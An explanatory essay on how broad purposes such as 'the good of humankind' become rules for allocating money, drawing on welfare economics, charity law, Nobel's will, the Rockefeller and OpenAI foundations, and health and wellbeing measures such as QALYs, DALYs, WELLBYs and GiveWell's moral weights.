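# Turning "the good of humankind" into rules for allocating resources

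## What must be decided before money can follow a purpose

Many organisations, including foundations, aid agencies, governments and some developers of artificial intelligence, describe their purpose as the welfare of everyone. Their budgets are finite, so somebody has to decide who gets the next dollar, donated organ or hour of a nurse's time. The person, body or program that decides is the allocator. An allocation rule is a procedure that takes the facts about the options and the budget and returns a list of who gets what. Economists and philosophers have argued about how to turn such a broad purpose into a precise rule since at least 1789, when Jeremy Bentham proposed to judge the interest of a community by adding up the happiness of its members.

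In 1981 the assembly of the World Health Organization (WHO) adopted a strategy for "health for all by the year 2000", but that goal contained no rule for dividing money. In *Distributing Health* (1988), the economist John Roemer examined how the WHO allocated its funds. He found some 54 programs and a dozen headline indicators, such as the number of countries with infant mortality below 50 per 1,000 births. Nobody had tried to combine the indicators into one measure of success. In a 1979 document, the WHO itself described the division of money between regions as a matter of "feeling one's way".

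### An example fund

An invented fund makes the problem concrete. All of its figures are fictional, and their only merit is that they are round. The fund has $100 million, and its trustees have one instruction, which is to serve the good of humankind. They have three options, and $1 million buys the following:

- Option A gives $500 each to 2,000 people who live on $500 a year, which doubles their income for one year.
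- Option B averts the deaths of 20 children now.
- Option C pays for pandemic preparedness and averts 100 expected deaths fifty years from now.

An "expected" result is the sum of all possible results, each multiplied by its probability. A 1 percent chance of preventing 10,000 deaths comes to 100 expected deaths prevented, the same as a certainty of preventing 100.

Trustees can all read the instruction correctly and still disagree about which option serves humankind best. One who prefers C can point out that it averts a death for $10,000, while B needs $50,000. One who prefers B can answer that the children are dying today and the pandemic may never come. Someone else can point out that A reaches a hundred times as many people as B.

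The people allocating the money must agree on a welfare measure, a common unit for counting both a doubled income and a saved life. They must decide who the beneficiaries are, including whether people not yet born are among them. They must also decide whether a gain counts for more when it goes to someone worse off, and whether it counts for less when it comes in fifty years. Then they need a way to turn the resulting scores into funding amounts, and a way to proceed when they disagree about any of this.

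In *Consequentialist Decision Theory and Utilitarian Ethics*, the economist Peter Hammond (1992) wanted any theory of social choice to explain whether foreigners, animals and unborn generations count, what it means to compare two people's welfare, whether anything besides welfare matters, and why society should have a complete ranking. He wrote that much earlier work, including much of his own, had left these things unexplained.

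### Purpose, criterion and rule

A purpose states a goal, a criterion ranks outcomes by how well they meet that goal, and an allocation rule specifies what the allocator should do given the available facts. These are easy to mix up, and mixing them up causes a lot of confusion about "doing the most good."

One purpose can support criteria that send money to different places. Roemer imagined an agency that wants to reduce infant mortality and measures success by each country's rate of infant survival. Even with the purpose and measure fixed, the agency could try to save the most infants overall, spending wherever another dollar raises survival most. Or it could raise the country with the lowest survival rate until it matches the next lowest, then raise both, and so on. If money achieves little in the worst-off country, the agency would spend there first under the second criterion but elsewhere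 under the first.

The WHO used neither. Its regional budgets mostly followed a simpler principle, that no region should lose money when the total grows. Roemer attributed this to politics, since every region has representatives and contributes to the budget. The WHO had no criterion connecting this rule to its purpose.

Turning a criterion into a rule is difficult because a good standard for judging results may not be a good procedure for making decisions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on consequentialism (the family of views that judge acts by their results) compares a criterion to the laws of physics that govern a golf ball, which determine where the ball lands even though no golfer solves the equations before swinging. Similarly, an investor who judges a portfolio by its total return may still do best by buying an index fund and leaving it alone.

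In *The Role(s) of Rules in Consequentialist Ethics*, the philosopher Brad Hooker (2020) explains why calculating the value of every option is usually a poor procedure, even for someone who accepts value as the criterion. People often don't know all their options, what might follow from each, or how good or likely the results would be. Finding out also takes time. Hooker's example is a commuter who walks to work for months, losing 45 minutes a day, while working out which of two cheap bicycles is the better buy. People also bias their estimates in their own favour, and others who know this will stop trusting them.

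If the fund's trustees spend $5 million on studies to choose between two options whose benefits differ by $2 million, they have failed by their own criterion. They may do better with a crude rule. Some critics object that the criterion is then useless, but the trustees can still use it to choose between crude rules and to replace one that performs badly.

### The social welfare function

A social welfare function is a formula that combines the welfare of everyone who counts into one ranking of outcomes. The economists Abram Bergson and Paul Samuelson developed the idea in the 1930s and 1940s and left its shape open. John Harsanyi, another economist, in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955), described Bergson's version as an arbitrary function whose form each person chooses according to his or her own ethical or political values. One fairly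 general form is

W = Σ a(i) · D(t) · v(u(i,t))

W is the sum of the product on the right over every person i and every date t. It scores the whole outcome, and a higher score means a better outcome. The parts are as follows.

- u(i,t) is the welfare of person i in year t, in whatever measure the allocator has picked.
- v turns that level of welfare into a contribution to the total. If v is a straight line, one more unit of welfare adds the same amount whoever gets it. If v is a curve that flattens as welfare rises, a unit adds more when it goes to someone who has little.
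- a(i) settles who counts. It is 1 for a full beneficiary and 0 for someone outside the circle, and nothing in the mathematics rules out a half.
- D(t) is the weight on a date. It can stay at 1 forever, or shrink year by year, or drop to 0 after some horizon.

In *Well-Being and Equity*, Matthew Adler defends a simpler version. It gives each person one number for the well-being of their whole life, passes each number through a curve that flattens as well-being rises, and adds up the results. It has no D(t), and it assumes that the same people exist whatever the allocator does. That assumption fits option C poorly, because many of the people option C would save do not exist yet.

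Comparing whole lives rather than single years can change who counts as worse off. Over a whole life, a child who would die at two has had far less than a man of forty who has always been poor, so a flattening v favours saving the child. Year by year, the child's life so far may have been no worse than the man's, which weakens the case for giving the child extra priority. Adler sticks with whole lives, though critics think that a period of severe hardship matters in itself, however the rest of the life goes.

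A formula like this also leaves things out. Adler concedes that a ranking based only on welfare cannot distinguish someone who is badly off through bad luck from someone who is badly off through recklessness. Other philosophers deny that the value of a whole outcome is the sum of its parts. Hammond answers that anything ethically relevant to a person can be included in the measure of that person's welfare. This preserves the formula, but most of the moral argument is then about how to define u, and a household survey could no longer measure it.

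Lastly, W ranks outcomes, but the trustees have to choose between actions whose outcomes they don't know. For each action, Adler computes W for every possible outcome, multiplies it by that outcome's probability, and adds the results. The 100 expected deaths in option C were calculated the same way.

### Why welfare must be comparable between people

The formula adds one person's welfare to another's, which many economists from the 1930s on thought was illegitimate. *The Possibility of Social Choice* (Sen, 1999) recounts how Lionel Robbins and others persuaded them that comparing different people's welfare had no scientific basis. "Every mind is inscrutable to every other mind", Robbins wrote. Economists fell back on a test named after Vilfredo Pareto, under which a change is an improvement only if it makes somebody better off and nobody worse off. This test doesn't help the fund choose between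 A and B, because moving money in either direction makes somebody worse off. Moving $1 million from A to B takes $500 away from each of 2,000 poor people, and moving it back means that 20 children die.

If the trustees vote instead, the majority's preferences can form a cycle, as the Marquis de Condorcet discovered in 1785. Suppose there are three trustees. The first ranks the options A, B, C; the second B, C, A; and the third C, A, B. A majority then prefers A to B, a majority prefers B to C, and a majority prefers C to A.

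Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that the problem extends beyond majority voting. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) sets out his conditions for a method of combining people's rankings. The method should handle any rankings people might have and always produce an ordering without cycles. It should respect unanimous preferences, compare two options using only people's rankings of those two, and not let one person dictate the result. With three or more options, no method meets all of these conditions.

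Arrow's methods use only people's rankings of the options, and Sen proposed using more information. Measuring how strongly each person prefers one option to another does not help if each person's preferences are measured on a separate scale. But if the allocator can compare well-being between people, some methods satisfy all of Arrow's conditions. Blackorby and Bossert (2004), in *Interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, also consider richer information the most promising way to avoid Arrow's impossibility result. The comparisons can be rough. In Sen's example, Nero's pleasure at the burning of Rome was surely smaller than the combined misery of the other Romans, and we can be confident of that without an exact common scale. Rough comparisons like this will rank some of a fund's options and leave others unranked.

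How much comparability an allocator needs depends on the shape of v. Harsanyi (2008) explains in *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* that if v is a straight line, everyone's welfare must be in the same units, but it doesn't matter where each person's scale starts. If v is a curve that flattens, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* notes that the allocator also needs a meaningful zero point.

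For example, suppose v is the square root. One option lifts a person from 0 to 4, which adds 2 to the total. Another lifts a different person from 9 to 16, which adds 1, so the first option ranks higher. If the scale instead started 100 points lower, every level would read 100 higher. Nobody's life would change, but the first gain would shrink to about 0.20 and the second to about 0.33, so the second option would rank higher. Anyone who wants to favour the worse off with a curve of this kind therefore has to say what level of welfare counts as zero.

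Harsanyi thought the sceptics had exaggerated the difficulty of comparing how much different people would benefit. Someone with a spare concert ticket asks which friend would enjoy it most, and officials ask much the same about public help. Their judgements will often be wrong, especially about people from very different backgrounds, but even the wrong ones are meaningful.

Harsanyi also argued for adding up individual utilities. Greaves lays out the argument's three premises in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*: each person's ranking of gambles follows the standard theory of rational choice under risk, the overall ranking does too, and a gamble that is at least as good for everyone and better for someone is better overall. It follows that the overall ranking must match a sum of individual utilities, given a suitable choice of scale for each person.

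Sen and the economist John Weymark objected that these utilities describe how people rank gambles, and that nobody has shown that they measure well-being. Greaves answers that "well-being" had no precise numerical scale before decision theory supplied one, so the dispute is largely about words. Adler keeps his flattening curve and instead rejects the premise that a gamble better for everyone beforehand must be better overall. The theorem supports adding up people's utilities, but it doesn't give an allocator a way to put two strangers' utilities on the same scale.

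### What the formula does with the example fund

Let a(i) be 1 for everyone, and let the unit of benefit be one year of doubled income. Two numbers are still missing. The first is a moral weight, the number of units that averting one death is worth. The second is D(50), the weight on a benefit fifty years away. Three trustees might choose these numbers as follows, with scores given per $1 million.

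| Trustee | A death averted is worth | D(50) | A | B | C | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 50 | 0.1 | 2,000 | 1,000 | 500 | A, B, C |
| Second | 300 | 0.1 | 2,000 | 6,000 | 3,000 | B, C, A |
| Third | 50 | 1 | 2,000 | 1,000 | 5,000 | C, A, B |

All three accept the same purpose, facts and formula, but each prefers a different option. A beats B whenever a death averted is worth less than 100 units. C beats B whenever D(50) is above one fifth, whatever a death is worth, because both options avert deaths. The comparison between B and C also depends on whether the measure is deaths or years of life, since counting deaths gives an eighty-year-old pandemic victim the same weight as a small child. It depends on a(i) too, because if only people alive today count, option C gets no credit for saving anyone who would be under fifty when the pandemic arrives.

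A ranking alone does not determine how to divide the money. The first trustee would get the highest W, 200,000, by putting the whole $100 million into A if every further million did as much as the first. An equal three-way split would score about 117,000 by the same trustee's numbers. Many boards would split the money anyway, but they would need a reason outside the formula.

The rankings in the table are the same ones that produced the cycle in the majority vote. Each trustee has fully compared the beneficiaries' welfare, as Sen's way out of Arrow's theorem recommends, but the board still can't decide because the trustees disagree about the weights. Sen anticipated this problem, noting that if comparisons between people are themselves value judgements, then combining different people's comparisons is another problem of social choice. If the trustees average their numbers, a death averted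 is worth about 133 units, D(50) is 0.4, and the money goes to C, but if they take the median of each number, it goes to A.

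## How founders, trustees and courts have given such purposes content

Trustees who cannot agree on what their instructions mean can ask a court for directions. English judges have dealt with broad instructions for more than two centuries. They ask whether anyone could tell if the trustees were breaking the trust, and rarely say which use of the money would do the most good.

### What a court can check

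In 1801 an Englishwoman made a will that left the remainder of her estate to the Bishop of Durham, to spend on whatever "objects of benevolence and liberality" he most approved of. The Bishop wanted none of it for himself, but her next of kin sued. In *Morice v The Bishop of Durham* (1804), Sir William Grant held that the gift failed, and the relatives got the money. Lord Eldon, the Lord Chancellor, upheld the decision in 1805. He reasoned that a court must be able to correct a trustee who misuses the money, and to carry out the trust itself if the trustee dies. It can do neither unless it can find out what the money is for. "Liberality" could cover a present to a rich friend, so no judge could have shown that the Bishop had broken his instructions by giving one.

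Grant accepted that a gift for charitable purposes does not fail, however general it is, even though the word "charitable" looks just as vague. Judges took the word's meaning from the preamble to a 1601 statute, which listed purposes such as relieving the poor, maintaining schools and repairing bridges, and they added others by analogy. If a donor gave no details, the Crown or the court supplied them. The Attorney General could also sue on the public's behalf, which matters because no particular person has a right to a charity's money.

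Caleb Diplock, who died in 1936, left the residue of his estate to "charitable or benevolent" purposes. His executors paid more than £200,000 to over a hundred charities before his relatives challenged the will. In 1944 the House of Lords held the gift void because the word "or" allowed the executors to choose purposes that were benevolent but not charitable. The relatives then recovered money from the charities.

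In *Pemsel* (1891), the House of Lords held that a Moravian trust that paid for missions abroad qualified for the income tax relief given to charities. Lord Macnaghten sorted charitable purposes into four categories: relieving poverty, advancing education, advancing religion, and other purposes beneficial to the community. Parliament has since lengthened the list for England and Wales to thirteen, the last of which, like his fourth, is open-ended.

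A charity must also benefit the public, which means the benefit must be real and reach a large enough section of the population. In 1949 the House of Lords refused charitable status to a convent of cloistered nuns. Their church taught that their prayers helped everyone, but nobody could prove it in court. Two years later the law lords refused the same status to a trust to educate the children of a tobacco group's employees. The group employed more than 110,000 people, but the law lords did not regard them as a section of the public because all they had in common was an employer.

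The example fund's three options would all count as charitable, because A relieves poverty, B saves lives and C protects public health. A judge would therefore let the trustees choose any of them or split the money. A court is more likely to reject the instruction itself, because "the good of humankind" is wider than charity. It could include campaigning to change the law, which English judges exclude from charity because they cannot tell whether a change would benefit the public. A careful lawyer would have added the word "charitable" to rule out such purposes.

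A purpose can also become obsolete. Francis Jackson of Boston, who died in 1861, left money to stir up public feeling against slavery, which the Thirteenth Amendment abolished four years later. In 1867 Massachusetts's highest court put the money towards educating freed slaves. It applied cy-près (Law French for "as near as possible"), a doctrine that lets a court redirect a charitable gift to a similar purpose when the original one has become impossible or impracticable.

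Courts usually will not use cy-près to change a charitable purpose just because the money could be put to better use. Beryl Buck, who died in 1975, left her estate for the needy and for other charitable purposes in Marin County, one of the richest counties in California. Her oil shares then rose in value from around $10 million to more than $250 million. The San Francisco Foundation, which distributed the money, asked a California court to let it spend part of it in neighbouring counties with more poor people. The court refused in 1986 because Marin still had charitable needs, so the purpose could still be carried out, and the chance to do more good elsewhere was not a ground for cy-près.

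### Nobel's will

In the will he signed in 1895, Alfred Nobel left most of his fortune to a fund whose yearly income would reward those who had "conferred the greatest benefit to humankind" during the preceding year. This standard is harder to apply than that of charity, because "greatest" requires ranking benefits and charity law provides no ranking.

Nobel made the ranking easier by dividing the income into five equal parts, for physics, chemistry, physiology or medicine, literature, and peace. The judges therefore do not have to decide whether the best novel did more for humankind than the best medicine, a comparison they could hardly make. Nobel gave no reason to think that the five fields matter equally. He also described what he wanted to reward in each field. For example, the physics prize was for the most important "discovery or invention", and the chemistry prize for the most important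 discovery or improvement.

The phrase "the preceding year" caused trouble, since few people can tell within a year which discovery mattered. The Nobel Foundation's statutes, which the Swedish government approved in 1900, reserved the prizes for recent work, or for older work whose importance had only lately become apparent. The judges could also withhold a prize if no work was good enough.

Those awarding the prizes still had to decide what "benefit" meant. Nobel entrusted the physics and chemistry prizes to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, which appointed a committee of five for each. For *Science by Nobel committee* (2022), the historian Gustav Källstrand read the reports these committees sent to the academy between 1901 and 1905, and followed some later disputes. He concludes that the committees took "benefit for humankind" to mean benefit for science. They looked for work that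 introduced new methods, confirmed existing theories or opened new fields of research. Practical use helped a candidate who already had scientific influence, but it could not replace that influence.

At the physics committee's first meeting, in January 1901, the chairman worried that people might think the award was a prize for inventors. The members agreed not to consider patented work, though the statutes allowed it. This is hard to reconcile with a will that mentions inventions and was written by a man who made his fortune from patents. The committee then judged Wilhelm Röntgen's discovery of X-rays and Philipp Lenard's work on cathode rays to be equal in scientific importance. It recommended that the two men share the prize, even though X-rays seemed likely to be useful in medicine. Two members, including the chemist Svante Arrhenius, said that practical benefit should decide the matter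 if the academy insisted on a single winner. The academy did want a single winner and chose Röntgen, so usefulness to the sick was in effect the tie-breaker.

The committees defended this reading by arguing that basic science brings practical benefits in the long run, so whoever rewards it rewards those benefits too. Källstrand calls this argument "post-dated utilitarianism", a phrase borrowed from the historian Steven Shapin. It may well be right about science in general, but the committees applied it unevenly. They gave Röntgen credit for medical uses that in 1901 were still mostly expectations. When they considered Guglielmo Marconi for the prize in 1903, they objected that he had built on other people's work and that the practical significance of his wireless telegraph was not yet well enough established.

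Källstrand cautions that the committees wrote their reports to persuade the academy, so the reports are better evidence of which arguments the committees expected to work than of what each member privately believed. Some academy members wanted practical benefit to count for more. Marconi won in 1909, but he shared the prize with Ferdinand Braun, a physicist whose inclusion gave the award scientific credibility. In 1912 the academy overruled the physics committee and gave the prize to Gustaf Dalén, who had invented automatic gas regulators for lighthouses. An accident had just blinded him, and the newspapers had made him a national hero.

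The rule about recent work also counted against Dmitri Mendeleev. In 1905 the chemistry committee regarded him as its most influential candidate, but his periodic table dated from 1869 and chemists had long accepted it. The prize went to Adolf von Baeyer, whose methods had helped to create the synthetic dye industry.

Nobel settled much of what "benefit" would mean when he picked the judges. The academy had about a hundred members, most of them academic researchers, and they had their own reasons to rank discoverers above engineers. A professor who had once worked with Nobel assured the people drafting the rules that Nobel had cared mainly about basic research. The same professor later wrote the medicine committee's 1926 guidelines, which defined "benefit" as originality and scientific significance.

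### The Rockefeller Foundation's charter

The oil magnate John D. Rockefeller set up his foundation in 1913 with even fewer instructions. Its New York State charter gave its purpose as promoting "the well-being of mankind throughout the world", with no list of fields and no outside judges. Rockefeller had first sought a charter from Congress and failed, partly because many politicians distrusted so much money in private hands. Within about a year he had given the foundation some $100 million, the same amount as in the example fund, though it was worth far more then.

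The trustees began with disease. Frederick Gates, a trustee and Rockefeller's adviser, believed that ill health caused most other human misery, including poverty. If he was right, money spent on health would also achieve much of what money spent on poverty would, and the trustees could put off deciding how to weigh health against poverty relief. The foundation extended a campaign against hookworm, an intestinal parasite that causes anaemia, from the American South to other countries, and paid for a modern medical school in Beijing. Its scientists later developed a yellow fever vaccine, and from the 1940s it funded crop research in Mexico that greatly raised wheat yields.

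The same charter also covered worse decisions. In 1914 militiamen and company guards killed miners and members of their families at Ludlow, Colorado, during a strike against a coal company that the Rockefellers controlled. The foundation then hired an expert to study industrial relations, and a federal commission heard complaints that the study served the family's business. In the 1920s and 1930s the foundation supported German institutes that worked on eugenics. None of this required amending the charter. Today the foundation describes its purpose as promoting the well-being of humanity by advancing opportunity and reversing the climate crisis, a goal the 1913 board could not have had in mind.

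### OpenAI's mission

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, began in 2015 as a nonprofit. Its stated mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) "benefits all of humanity". It defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. A reorganisation completed in October 2025 left the nonprofit, now named the OpenAI Foundation, with control of the business and a stake of about 26 percent.

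The Foundation's board can therefore pursue the mission through the company's products as well as through grants, though the grants are much easier to trace. Brian Mittendorf, an accounting professor who studies nonprofits, said in WTOP News' *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants* (2026) that people tend to focus on the money, but that it matters just as much whether the product itself serves humanity.

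In October 2025 the Foundation committed $25 billion, with no time frame, to curing diseases and to "AI resilience", its name for preparing society for the problems AI brings. In March 2026 its board chair, Bret Taylor, said in *Update on the OpenAI Foundation* that it expected to invest at least $1 billion over the next year. The money would go to life sciences, jobs and the economy, AI resilience, and community programs, and some of it would count towards the $25 billion. For comparison, the nonprofit granted about $7.6 million in 2024. In 2025 it gave $40.5 million to 208 nonprofits through a community fund, according to Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation's $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026).

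The first science program, launched in April 2026, provides more than $100 million to six research institutions for work on Alzheimer's disease. In *AI for Alzheimer's*, Jacob Trefethen, the head of life sciences, argues that the disease fits the mission because it is a huge problem, is getting worse as populations age, and has so many interacting causes that AI is well suited to studying it. Death rates from heart disease, infections and some cancers have fallen, while efforts against Alzheimer's have mostly failed.

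These are sensible reasons to look at Alzheimer's, but they don't include an estimate of benefit per dollar. The record of failure can also be a reason to look elsewhere. Researchers have tested more than 100 Alzheimer's drugs in clinical trials since 2000, and almost all of them failed or had unwanted side effects. Trefethen regards the disease as a clear test of what AI can do for health. A trustee of the example fund comparing Alzheimer's with option B would want to know how likely AI is to succeed.

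The program that followed in September comes closer to having a criterion. In *Public Data for Health*, Mahajan and Trefethen (2026) announced more than $125 million in grants for open scientific datasets and argued that some very valuable datasets may never exist because no single institution has enough reason to pay for them. By this criterion, staff should look for work that others would leave undone. That narrows the choice considerably but doesn't rank one missing dataset above another.

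The OpenAI Foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026) describes another $50 million that went in October to 163 American nonprofits offering services such as legal aid, arts programs and local news. Americans are about 4 percent of humanity. The Foundation could reply that no single grant has to reach everyone, and the open datasets are available to researchers anywhere. That month it also joined the Rockefeller Foundation in a $50 million program to help cities around the world use AI in public services. The partners hope to reach up to 100 million residents, which would come to about 50 cents each.

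The Alzheimer's, data and community grants add up to at least $275 million. TMTPost's *OpenAI非营利基金会资产达1670亿美元，成为美国资产规模最大的慈善机构*, a Chinese news brief of December 4, 2026, gives a higher figure of $1 billion in grant commitments approved over the previous eight months, with several hundred million dollars already paid. The brief draws on a tax filing that stops at the end of 2025, so this figure must come from elsewhere. If it is right, the Foundation has met its March pledge early, at least in commitments. The $1 billion is about 0.6 percent of the Foundation's assets, which the New York Times took from the same filing in a report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026).

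Elon Musk, who helped found OpenAI and gave it $38 million, sued in 2024 to enforce its mission, which he accused its leaders of betraying for profit. OpenAI's lawyers answered that no binding agreement required the company to remain purely a nonprofit. On May 18, 2026, after a three-week trial in Oakland, a jury found that Musk had sued too late, and the judge adopted the finding and dismissed the case. According to International Business Times' *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026), the deadlines had fallen between August 2021 and August 2022. The court therefore did not have to decide whether OpenAI had broken its founding commitments, as International Business Times' *Elon Musk Refuses to Accept OpenAI Lawsuit Defeat* (2026) points out.

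Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit. His company xAI brought an appeal there in the summer of 2026, but in a separate case about trade secrets. In his own appeal, Musk would have to overcome the finding on timing before any court considered the mission.

Even a ruling on the merits might have done little to clarify what the mission requires. The two sides disagreed mostly about whether OpenAI had promised to stay a nonprofit, and a judge can compare a company's structure with a promise. A judge deciding whether ChatGPT has left humanity better off would face the same problem as in the case of the cloistered nuns, on a much larger scale.

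### How much to leave to the trustees

The argument for giving trustees discretion is that founders cannot foresee how circumstances will change. Jackson could not know that slavery would end within a few years of his death, or Buck that her shares would multiply in value. Had Rockefeller restricted his foundation to hookworm in 1913, it could not have paid to develop a yellow fever vaccine or better wheat.

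The case for specifying a purpose is that trustees interpret a vague phrase according to what they already value, and outsiders then have little basis for holding them to account. The Nobel committees consisted of scientists, and they decided that humankind benefits most from science. The OpenAI Foundation, whose wealth is almost entirely a stake in an AI company, says it has a "broad mandate", and most of its programs so far help people to use AI. That choice follows from its mission, which concerns AGI, and the community grantees may use any company's tools or none. Still, a critic who suspected a conflict of interest could not settle the matter by consulting the words "benefits all of humanity".

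Both arguments are sound, but they apply to different parts of an instruction. Founders are bad at predicting which disease or which county will need money in fifty years, so they should not name one. They are better placed to state who counts and how to compare benefits, because those choices depend much less on facts that will change.

If the example fund's founder had written "avert as many deaths as possible within twenty years", the trustees would have to choose option B and keep to that deadline even if the price of saving a child rose tenfold. If the founder had written "count every death averted equally, whenever it happens", they would choose C today, and could switch to B if new research cut the estimate for C below 20 deaths averted per million dollars. The second instruction lets the trustees respond to new evidence, and an outsider can check whether they followed it. It also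 binds them to counting future deaths the same as present ones, which many of them may reject. A founder who is unsure of that view would do better to specify how the trustees should settle such disagreements.

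## Choosing the unit in which benefit is counted

A founder who tells trustees to count every death averted equally has already chosen deaths averted as the measure of welfare. The example fund's option A scores zero on that measure because it doubles the incomes of 2,000 people but prevents no deaths. Economists and health researchers have developed finer units, but each captures some benefits better than others.

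### Years of healthy life

The quality-adjusted life year (QALY) combines how long people live with how healthy they are. Every state of health has a score on a scale where 1 is full health and 0 is as bad as being dead. One QALY is a year in full health, or two years in a state that scores 0.5.

Researchers get the scores by asking people. In a time trade-off question, an interviewer describes a state of health, such as walking with difficulty and in moderate pain. The respondent chooses between ten years in that state and a shorter time in full health, and the interviewer changes the shorter time until the two seem equally good to the respondent. If that happens at seven years, the state scores 7/10, or 0.7. People rate some states as worse than death, which gives those states negative scores. In a large British survey in the 1990s, the worst state on a standard questionnaire scored about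 −0.6.

Suppose a patient would live four years with a quality-of-life score of 0.5 without a drug, and six years with a score of 0.75 with it. The drug raises the total from 2 quality-adjusted life years (QALYs) to 4.5, a gain of 2.5. If the drug costs £50,000, each QALY gained costs £20,000. NICE, which assesses treatments for the health service in England, would compare that figure with a threshold.

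The disability-adjusted life year (DALY) measures loss, so an allocator tries to avert DALYs. Researchers developed it in the early 1990s to compare the harm that different diseases do around the world. The formula is

DALYs = years of life lost + years lived with disability

The first term is the gap between the age at death and a standard life expectancy that is the same for every country. The second is the number of years with a condition, multiplied by a disability weight that runs from 0 for full health to 1 for a state equivalent to death. Someone who lives forty years with a condition weighted 0.2 and then dies ten years early has lost 8 + 10 = 18 DALYs.

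The original DALY also had age weights and a discount rate. A year of life at 25 counted about one and a half times as much as an average year, and a year at age two about a third as much, partly because young adults support children and the old. A discount of 3 percent a year shrank eighty lost years to about thirty. Critics objected that a measure of health should not rate people by their usefulness. The researchers dropped both adjustments in the global study they published in 2012. An infant's death then counted for about 86 DALYs instead of about 33, though a slightly longer standard lifespan explains a little of the rise.

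Neither unit counts income, schooling or a family's grief. Option A would produce QALYs only to the extent that cash makes people healthier. It may, since recent studies found that fewer infants died in households that received $1,000.

### The disability objection

Suppose two people would each live twenty more years if rescued, one in full health and the other with a disability that gives each year a weight of 0.6. Rescuing the first yields 20 QALYs and rescuing the second yields 12, so an allocator who maximises QALYs saves the first. thesteveway, in *The Math of a Life*, objects to a system in which a year lived "in a body like mine counts as less". The philosopher John Harris called this double jeopardy, because the disability, already a misfortune, also lowers the person's priority for rescue. In 2010 the United States Congress barred Medicare, the public insurance program for older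 people, from using a cost-per-QALY threshold to decide what it covers.

Defenders of the QALY reply that the low score also justifies funding treatment. If a year with the disability counted as a full year, curing it would count as no gain, and the money would go to other patients. Another reply is that the scores are wrong. The general public tends to imagine disability as worse than disabled people report it to be, so basing the scores on disabled people's answers would narrow the gap between 12 and 20, but it would also reduce the measured benefit of treating their disabilities.

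Some analysts instead count every year of added life as a full year, whoever gets it, and use quality scores only for treatments that improve health. This removes the discrimination in the rescue case but makes the arithmetic inconsistent. Saving the disabled person scores 20, and curing the disability afterwards adds 0.4 × 20 = 8, for a total of 28. Saving somebody who is already healthy scores only 20, though both people end up with twenty healthy years.

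That inconsistency seems tolerable when the choice is whose life to save. It is harder to accept when a single patient must choose between two years in good health and two years in severe pain, because the amended rule would score both the same.

### Life satisfaction

A WELLBY, or wellbeing-adjusted life year, is one point of life satisfaction on a scale from 0 to 10, for one person for one year. The scores come from survey questions such as "Overall, how satisfied are you with your life nowadays?" In 2021 the British Treasury included the unit in its guidance on appraising public policies and recommended valuing each WELLBY at £13,000 in 2019 prices. A program that raises the satisfaction of 1,000 people by half a point for two years yields 1,000 WELLBYs, worth £13 million.

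Measuring benefit by self-reported life satisfaction lets officials count loneliness or noise, which QALYs mostly miss, and it leaves each person to judge how much health and money matter in their own life. The weakness is that people adapt to hardship. Someone who has never had enough to eat may still report a 6 out of 10, and the measure would then fail to count their hunger.

Adding up the answers also makes sense only if every step on the scale is the same size and one person's 6 means about the same as another's. Suppose one program moves someone from 3 to 5, and another moves someone from 8 to 9. Measured in points, the first does twice as much good, but the second does more if the step from 8 to 9 is more than twice as large as each step between 3 and 5. In 2019 the economists Timothy Bond and Kevin Lang showed that stretching the scale in this way could reverse many prominent findings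 about who is happier.

Caspar Kaiser and Andrew Oswald replied in 2022 with evidence from surveys that had followed people in three countries for decades. The lower people's scores, the more likely they were to leave a job, a partner or a neighbourhood, and the relationship was close to a straight line. This is decent evidence that the steps on the scale are roughly equal on average, but weaker evidence about whether a farmer in Ghana and an office worker in Britain use the numbers in the same way.

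Valuing a life saved also requires a neutral point, the level of satisfaction at which being alive is no better or worse for a person than not being alive. The Happier Lives Institute's *Estimating moral weights* (2020) needed one when it used WELLBYs to value both a year of doubled consumption and the death of a child under five.

When an option affects how long people live, its total in WELLBYs depends on the neutral point, the level of satisfaction counted as zero. Some invented numbers illustrate this. If doubling an income raises satisfaction by 0.3 points for a year, $1 million spent on option A yields 600 WELLBYs. If each of the 20 children whom option B saves goes on to live sixty years at a satisfaction of 5, a neutral point of 2 makes each year worth 3 points, and B yields 3,600 WELLBYs. With a neutral point of 4.5, each year is worth 0.5 points and B yields 600, the same as A.

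### Doublings of income

The number of doublings is the base-2 logarithm of new income divided by old income. Going from $500 to $1,000 is one doubling, going to $2,000 is two, and going to $750 is about 0.58. For someone on $50,000, an extra $500 is about 0.014 of a doubling. The $1 million that buys 2,000 doublings in option A would buy about 29 if the recipients had incomes of $50,000. Using this unit means treating every doubling as worth the same at any income, and some economists think the value of extra money falls faster or more slowly than that as income rises.

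Researchers usually measure consumption rather than income, because many poor households grow their own food. They ask what people bought or ate in the past week or two.

Counting only doublings of consumption leaves out illness and can make a death look like a gain. Take a family of five that lives on $2,500, or $500 each. If one child dies and the family's income stays the same, the other four have $625 each. An allocator who looked only at consumption per person would record a gain of about 1.3 doublings across the four of them.

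### Moral weights

A moral weight sets how much one unit of benefit counts relative to another. GiveWell, an American nonprofit that looks for the most cost-effective charities, directed $397 million to programs in 2024 and publishes the weights it uses. Its *Apples, Oranges, and Outcomes* roughly estimates that $10,000 could double the consumption of about 15 very poor people for a year, correct clubfoot (a deformity that makes walking painful) in eight children, or prevent two children from dying of malaria.

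GiveWell (2025) assigns a value of 1 to doubling one person's consumption for one year, 30 to averting a lifetime of clubfoot, and 116 to averting the death of a child under five from malaria. With these values, cash scores 15, far below clubfoot at 240 and malaria at 232, though the estimate for cash covers only its direct effects.

For illness, GiveWell starts from the disability weights used for DALYs. Clubfoot in both feet has a weight of 0.237, so fifty years of it amount to about 12 years lived with disability. GiveWell values each of those years at 2.3 doublings, for a total of about 27, close to the 30 above. It got the 2.3 by dividing the value of averting a death at each age from ten up by the years a person of that age has left, then averaging the results.

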